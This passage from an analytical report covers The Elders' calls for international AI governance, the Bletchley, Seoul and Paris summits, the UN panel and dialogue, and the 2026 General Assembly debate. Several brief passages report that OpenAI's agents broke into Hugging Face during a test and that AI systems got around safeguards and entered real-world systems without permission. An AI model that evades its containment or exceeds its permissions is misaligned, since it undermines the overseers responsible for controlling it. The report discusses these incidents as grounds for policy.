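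Afina and Lewis suggested releasing AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, rather than copying nuclear controls. Their models for an international body were the UN's climate science panel and the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules on radio.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants to combine the climate and nuclear models. In *What AI Governance Demands*, Palacio (2026) accepts that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, more embedded in commerce and harder to verify, but she sees this as a reason for more checking, because verification has to make up for the lack of trust. Her proposed "AI Paris Agreement" would let countries make commitments and strengthen them over time, as they do on climate, but with common thresholds, compulsory incident reports and independent testing of the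 most dangerous systems.

The flexibility could be a weakness in an AI agreement. A country's carbon cuts help a little whatever its neighbours do, but one reckless AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. An agreement that let major developers choose modest commitments might therefore protect nobody.

The history of nuclear diplomacy does not suggest that governments will agree soon. Robinson compared 2023 with 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in the American lead. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep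 nuclear weapons from spreading.

Chatham House (2026) is similarly pessimistic about AI. It argues that current political and economic incentives make coordination "close to impossible", and that governments and companies should prepare to act after an AI crisis. The Elders blame poor leadership, but if Chatham House is right, better leaders would achieve little before a crisis and would need a plan ready when one came. Hatz notes that for a few years after the first atomic bombs, people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed extreme.

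### From an agency to common standards

The Elders have asked for different things since 2023, and some of the requests come from wider groups that Santos joined.

| Date | Whose words | The request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Elders | A treaty creating an AI safety agency |
| Mid-2024 | Robinson, as chair | The same agency, with binding global rules |
| October 2024 | The Elders | A "connecting role" for the UN |
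| March 2026 | Five Elders and eleven outside experts | A more inclusive global dialogue, with an essential role for the UN |
| 2026 | The Elders' programme page | A "global norm-setting body" and stronger legal frameworks |
| July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, with Santos as a signatory | Verification, evaluations and a coordinated slowdown |
| September 2026 | The Elders | Talks on common safety standards, led by the USA and China |

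The Elders stopped mentioning the agency after mid-2024. They had not given up on binding rules, and still called for "enforceable regulation" that October, when they welcomed the UN's connecting role. But the IAEA is useful mainly because it checks what states do, and the programme page drops that distinctive part of the nuclear model, keeping only the idea of a global body that sets norms. A likely reason is that governments were prepared to discuss panels and dialogues at the UN but showed little sign of wanting an inspectorate.

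In their *AI Principles for Leaders*, published on 21 September 2026, The Elders moved the starting point for international rules from the General Assembly to the United States and China. This addresses the largest flaw in the NPT analogy, since the two countries with the leading developers would have to restrain themselves first. It fits less well with the group's wish for poorer countries to have a say. Palacio had warned that a framework would lack legitimacy if it looked like an American instrument or an alliance against China. A framework agreed only by the United States and China could seem just as illegitimate to other countries.

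The Elders now cite the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as precedents, alongside nuclear arms control. The ozone treaty may be a better guide to sharing AI's benefits, because it bound the countries whose companies made the harmful chemicals, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes.

The request for "common AI safety standards" is modest, and the preamble does not specify who would check them. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) made a similar recommendation about seven weeks earlier. Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards, arguing that rivals need only a common sense of threat to begin talking. In the week The Elders published their principles, leaders of 22 countries and institutions also asked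 UN members to set common rules (El Pregonero, *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada*, 2026).

### Can governments slow AI without slowing progress?

The July declaration was more demanding. According to Greminger, the laureates' assembly issued it on 16 July as the Rome Declaration. Inter Press Service's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) places the signing in Rome's city hall and gives the declaration a title that nearly matches the subtitle of the text on The Elders' website, so the two are probably the same document.

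Santos and his fellow Elder Denis Mukwege both signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's call for governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluation. The Assembly also wanted a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and control. It said developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models break them. On institutions, it asked only for more research and dialogue.

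Less than ten weeks later, The Elders told leaders that the goal of cooperation on AI "is not to slow progress" but to make the technology safe, trustworthy and beneficial for everyone. They added that international agreements could allow innovation and commercial competition. Santos had signed the earlier text and chaired The Elders.

The two can be reconciled, with some effort. Governments could "enable" a slowdown by building the means to slow down together, without using them immediately. A slowdown can also serve another goal, as a speed limit serves to prevent crashes. And the declaration is about frontier development, while "progress" can include better medicines and schools from existing systems.

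Together, these proposals would have governments agree on safety standards and let developers who meet them continue. If nobody could show that the next generation of systems was safe, everyone would wait. The declaration's clause on self-improving AI is already a conditional ban of this kind.

Neither the declaration nor the September principle on cooperation specifies what would trigger a general slowdown or who would decide that the condition had been met. A president who had joined negotiations on the assurance that they were not meant to slow progress could reasonably object when asked to hold back the country's leading AI company.

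A slowdown would also require much more checking than common standards would. Governments can test a model when a company wants to release it, and they can do much of that work under national law. To slow training, they would need to know about every large training run in the world, including one on 3,200 chips in a building that satellites can't identify.

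## What governments did, and how The Elders judged it

Governments have mostly chosen lighter measures than inspections or a coordinated slowdown. Since 2023 they have held AI summits and, through the UN, created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but none of these can order a company or country to do anything. Binding rules for AI developers come from individual jurisdictions, including the European Union, China, South Korea and some American states.

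### The summits and their voluntary promises

In November 2023 the British government brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park. The countries attending, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that frontier AI carries risks they should study and manage together. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they also backed a scientific report on AI led by Yoshua Bengio. Some of them agreed with the leading developers that governments would test the next generation of models before release, each country "depending on their circumstances", but there was no penalty for anyone who failed to follow through.

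Several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and some suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The chair left these ideas for later summits, but the Seoul and Paris summits did not take them up.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish limits on the risk they would accept from their models, and not to develop or release any model they could not keep within those limits. The companies set the limits themselves, and no outside body could enforce them. Several governments also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, in an international network.

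The Elders' main text on the summits is a response by Mary Robinson, published while she was chair. She welcomed the collaboration in Seoul, particularly between the United States and China, but objected that the commitments "remain voluntary" and said safety could not be left to deals between corporations and a few countries. She wanted binding rules agreed globally, and repeated the call for an international AI safety body. She found legislation more encouraging, and named the EU's AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047. The EU act became law, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September, and the state passed a milder law a year later.

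The Paris summit of February 2025 moved further from what Robinson had asked for. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a statement that dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", but added none of their own on testing frontier models. China and India signed, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the series. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

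The Elders appear to have made no statement on the Bletchley or Paris summits or on the February 2026 summit in India. But in October 2024 they praised the series as a whole for bringing the United States and China together and for the proposed network of institutes, without repeating Robinson's complaint about voluntary promises.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

That October statement was mainly about the Global Digital Compact, in which UN members had agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, so it isn't legally binding.

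Twelve Elders, including Santos, signed the statement on 21 October 2024, ten days before the group announced that he would become chair. They called the panel and dialogue "timely" and urged world leaders to put the Compact into practice. They also wanted the UN to connect the many national and regional efforts so that countries without advanced AI could take part in the decisions. A few months earlier, Robinson had hoped for "bold and ambitious recommendations" from an advisory body appointed by António Guterres. The body's final report stopped short of proposing an AI agency, but The Elders welcomed it.

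Santos sounded less satisfied in January 2025, when he said that AI was still advancing faster than governments' ability to govern it. Neither the panel nor the dialogue existed yet. The General Assembly passed the resolution creating the dialogue later that year, and delegates first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, nearly two years after the Compact.

About 1,500 people attended the two-day meeting, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). It was the first global forum created by the General Assembly where all 193 member states could discuss AI governance with companies, academics and civil society. The meeting covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls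 for adaptable rules and a move from abstract ethics to practice, but mentions no decisions. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) says the next session will be in New York in May 2027. Governments will then have met twice in the two years and eight months since they adopted the Compact.

The panel has worked much faster. Its 40 experts wrote their first report in three months and presented it in Geneva, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). On 21 September they followed it with a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) quotes the panel as saying that safeguards were "unravelling". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarises the brief as warning of a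 slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

This is the closest thing to an official international assessment of the danger The Elders describe, and "slight but real" is more cautious than their language. The panel advises governments but has no power over developers. President Lula of Brazil complained that September that a few technology companies were bypassing both the UN and its panel.

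### The call to action of March 2026

A month after the India summit, Santos and fifteen others published their call to action, which did not mention the summit. The other Elders who signed were Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland, Helen Clark and Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former president of Mongolia. Five of the outside signatories were computer scientists or AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Cynthia Dwork, Wendy Hall and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Kate Crawford, Lucy Suchman and Alondra Nelson study technology's effects on society. The remaining three were Marietje Schaake, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology.

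They named three areas as particularly urgent:

- **Peace and security.** Armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early, and this has already helped them to break international law. Where AI adds to the danger from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the result could be a catastrophe.
- **Rule of law and human rights.** AI makes mass surveillance and discrimination easier, and it drives political disinformation that destroys trust.
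- **Environmental sustainability.** Data centres use more electricity than entire countries and deplete water in places that are already short of it.

Although Bengio and Russell were among them, the signatories did not use the word "existential" or warn about AI escaping human control. They wrote that "AI safety" must be broadened to include social, political and economic effects. At Bletchley the term had mostly covered severe misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them.

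The wider meaning of "AI safety" gives more countries a reason to care. Kenya has no frontier developer, but Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026) could link the call to Kenya's own shortages of energy and water. The drawback is that a government could do a good deal for AI safety in this sense without ever testing a model. This was already visible in Paris, where governments welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use and reduced frontier safety to a short paragraph.

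### Three arguments the signatories rejected

In the call, The Elders and their co-signatories also described as "misleading" three claims about why governments cannot or should not regulate AI: that the technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They did not explain why, so the claims need testing against what governments and companies have done.

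Laws take years to write and AI models change within months, so legislators may be regulating a technology that has already changed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply only in August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

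Legislators have found ways to cope with the pace, though. EU law lets the Commission update, without new legislation, the computing threshold that helps decide which models face the strictest duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not prescribe particular technical tests. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Governments can therefore regulate AI, but they have not shown that they can keep up with it, and the UN panel thinks safeguards are falling behind.

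The best case for self-regulation is that companies understand their models far better than any ministry does and acted first. Seven had published safety policies before the Bletchley summit opened, and SB 53 largely turned that practice into law. But a company can weaken a voluntary policy when a rival gets ahead, and some companies no longer want to be left to regulate themselves. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

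The signatories were right to reject this argument, but the laws have not solved the problem. The EU's rules and SB 53 already applied when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Requiring companies to plan and report may help everyone learn from an accident, but it does not keep a badly run test contained.

The argument about competition is harder to dismiss. Politicians would say that falling behind is itself unsafe, because if careful countries hold back their developers, a less careful one will build the most powerful systems first and decide how to use them. The signatories answered a weaker argument that few politicians would make, that rivalry matters more than public safety.

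In their September principles, The Elders replied that "setting rules does not mean falling behind." The evidence so far supports them, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, sell their models in Europe and still lead the field. But testing and paperwork are a small burden for companies of that size. No government has yet tried a rule strict enough to put its developers' lead at risk, so nobody knows how much such a rule would hold them back. A government that fears being overtaken also has a reason to want an agreement that binds its rival too, which is what The Elders are asking for.

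### "Super intelligence" at the General Assembly

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday 21 September, the day The Elders published their principles, the leaders of Finland and Norway released an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed it. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission.

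The leaders wanted mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. News reports described this as a demand for binding safety measures, which is fair for testing. But the appeal is not binding, and the leaders committed only to exploring the idea of an institution. Neither the United States nor China signed, and France and Britain were also missing from the first list of signatories.

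On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and an international framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. Less than an hour later President Trump told the Assembly that the US government would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" undersold it. He said the US "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control it, as RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports.

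Trump's first reason was that the danger is exaggerated. He said the people warning that AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. As Borenstein points out, the 2018 UN report that Trump had in mind said the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, not that everyone would die by then. Even if climate scientists had been wrong, that would be weak evidence about whether an AI agent can break out of a test.

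His other reasons, competition and control, carry more weight. *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that Trump promised the United States would win the race for superintelligence. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said in a speech covered by China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that the country would watch the technology closely and lead safely and responsibly, so he left room for American oversight but refused to share it with other governments. An international body would give those governments, including China's, a say over American companies, and Washington could not be certain that China was keeping its side of the bargain. Better verification would address the worry about cheating, but not an objection in principle to foreign oversight.

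Other leaders wanted both safeguards and a role in developing AI. President Macron called for the capacity to audit models independently and said France meant to compete in building them. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann told Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had treated it as a non-issue, and that the useful debate was about which mechanisms keep powerful systems under control.

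The day before Trump spoke, The Elders had asked the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. The closest the two countries came was discussing a channel for raising AI concerns with each other, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that Thursday. Such a channel could matter in an emergency, but it would not commit either country to a safety standard.

On 9 November, a smaller group of countries, made up of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, signed a declaration in support of a Paris call for AI safety with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised strict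 compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation, but that promise has force only where such standards exist in law. Even so, American companies signed a text that their own government had not. The initial signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

### Can any decision be traced to The Elders?

The institution that the 22 leaders wanted to explore looks much like the agency The Elders had proposed in 2023, and less like anything in the principles The Elders released on the same day. The resemblance is weak evidence that The Elders influenced the leaders, because Guterres and Sam Altman had backed the same idea and the leaders do not mention The Elders. The leaders cite AI systems that had got around safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and warnings from scientists and executives. Euronews'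 *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) gives the same explanation for AI's prominence that week.

The Elders could, however, have had some influence through personal connections. Thigo signed the call to action in March, and William Ruto, the Kenyan president he serves, signed the leaders' appeal in September. Crawford sits on an AI council that advises Pedro Sánchez of Spain, another signatory. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was once Brundtland's chief of staff at the World Health Organization. Such influence might leave no public trace. But people who already agree also tend to appoint one another and sign statements together, and nobody involved has publicly credited the group.

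The Elders welcomed the UN panel and dialogue after governments had agreed to them. Beforehand, they had asked for an agency created by treaty, but no government is known to have asked the International Law Commission to draft such a treaty.

The Elders' most direct part in a government initiative has been on autonomous weapons. On 23 September 2026 they co-sponsored a forum in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, along with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute. Santos spoke, and ministers urged states to open treaty negotiations at a November conference of the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that earlier that month more than 70 states had already declared themselves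 willing to negotiate. The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so the hard part was winning over the few states that could block negotiations.
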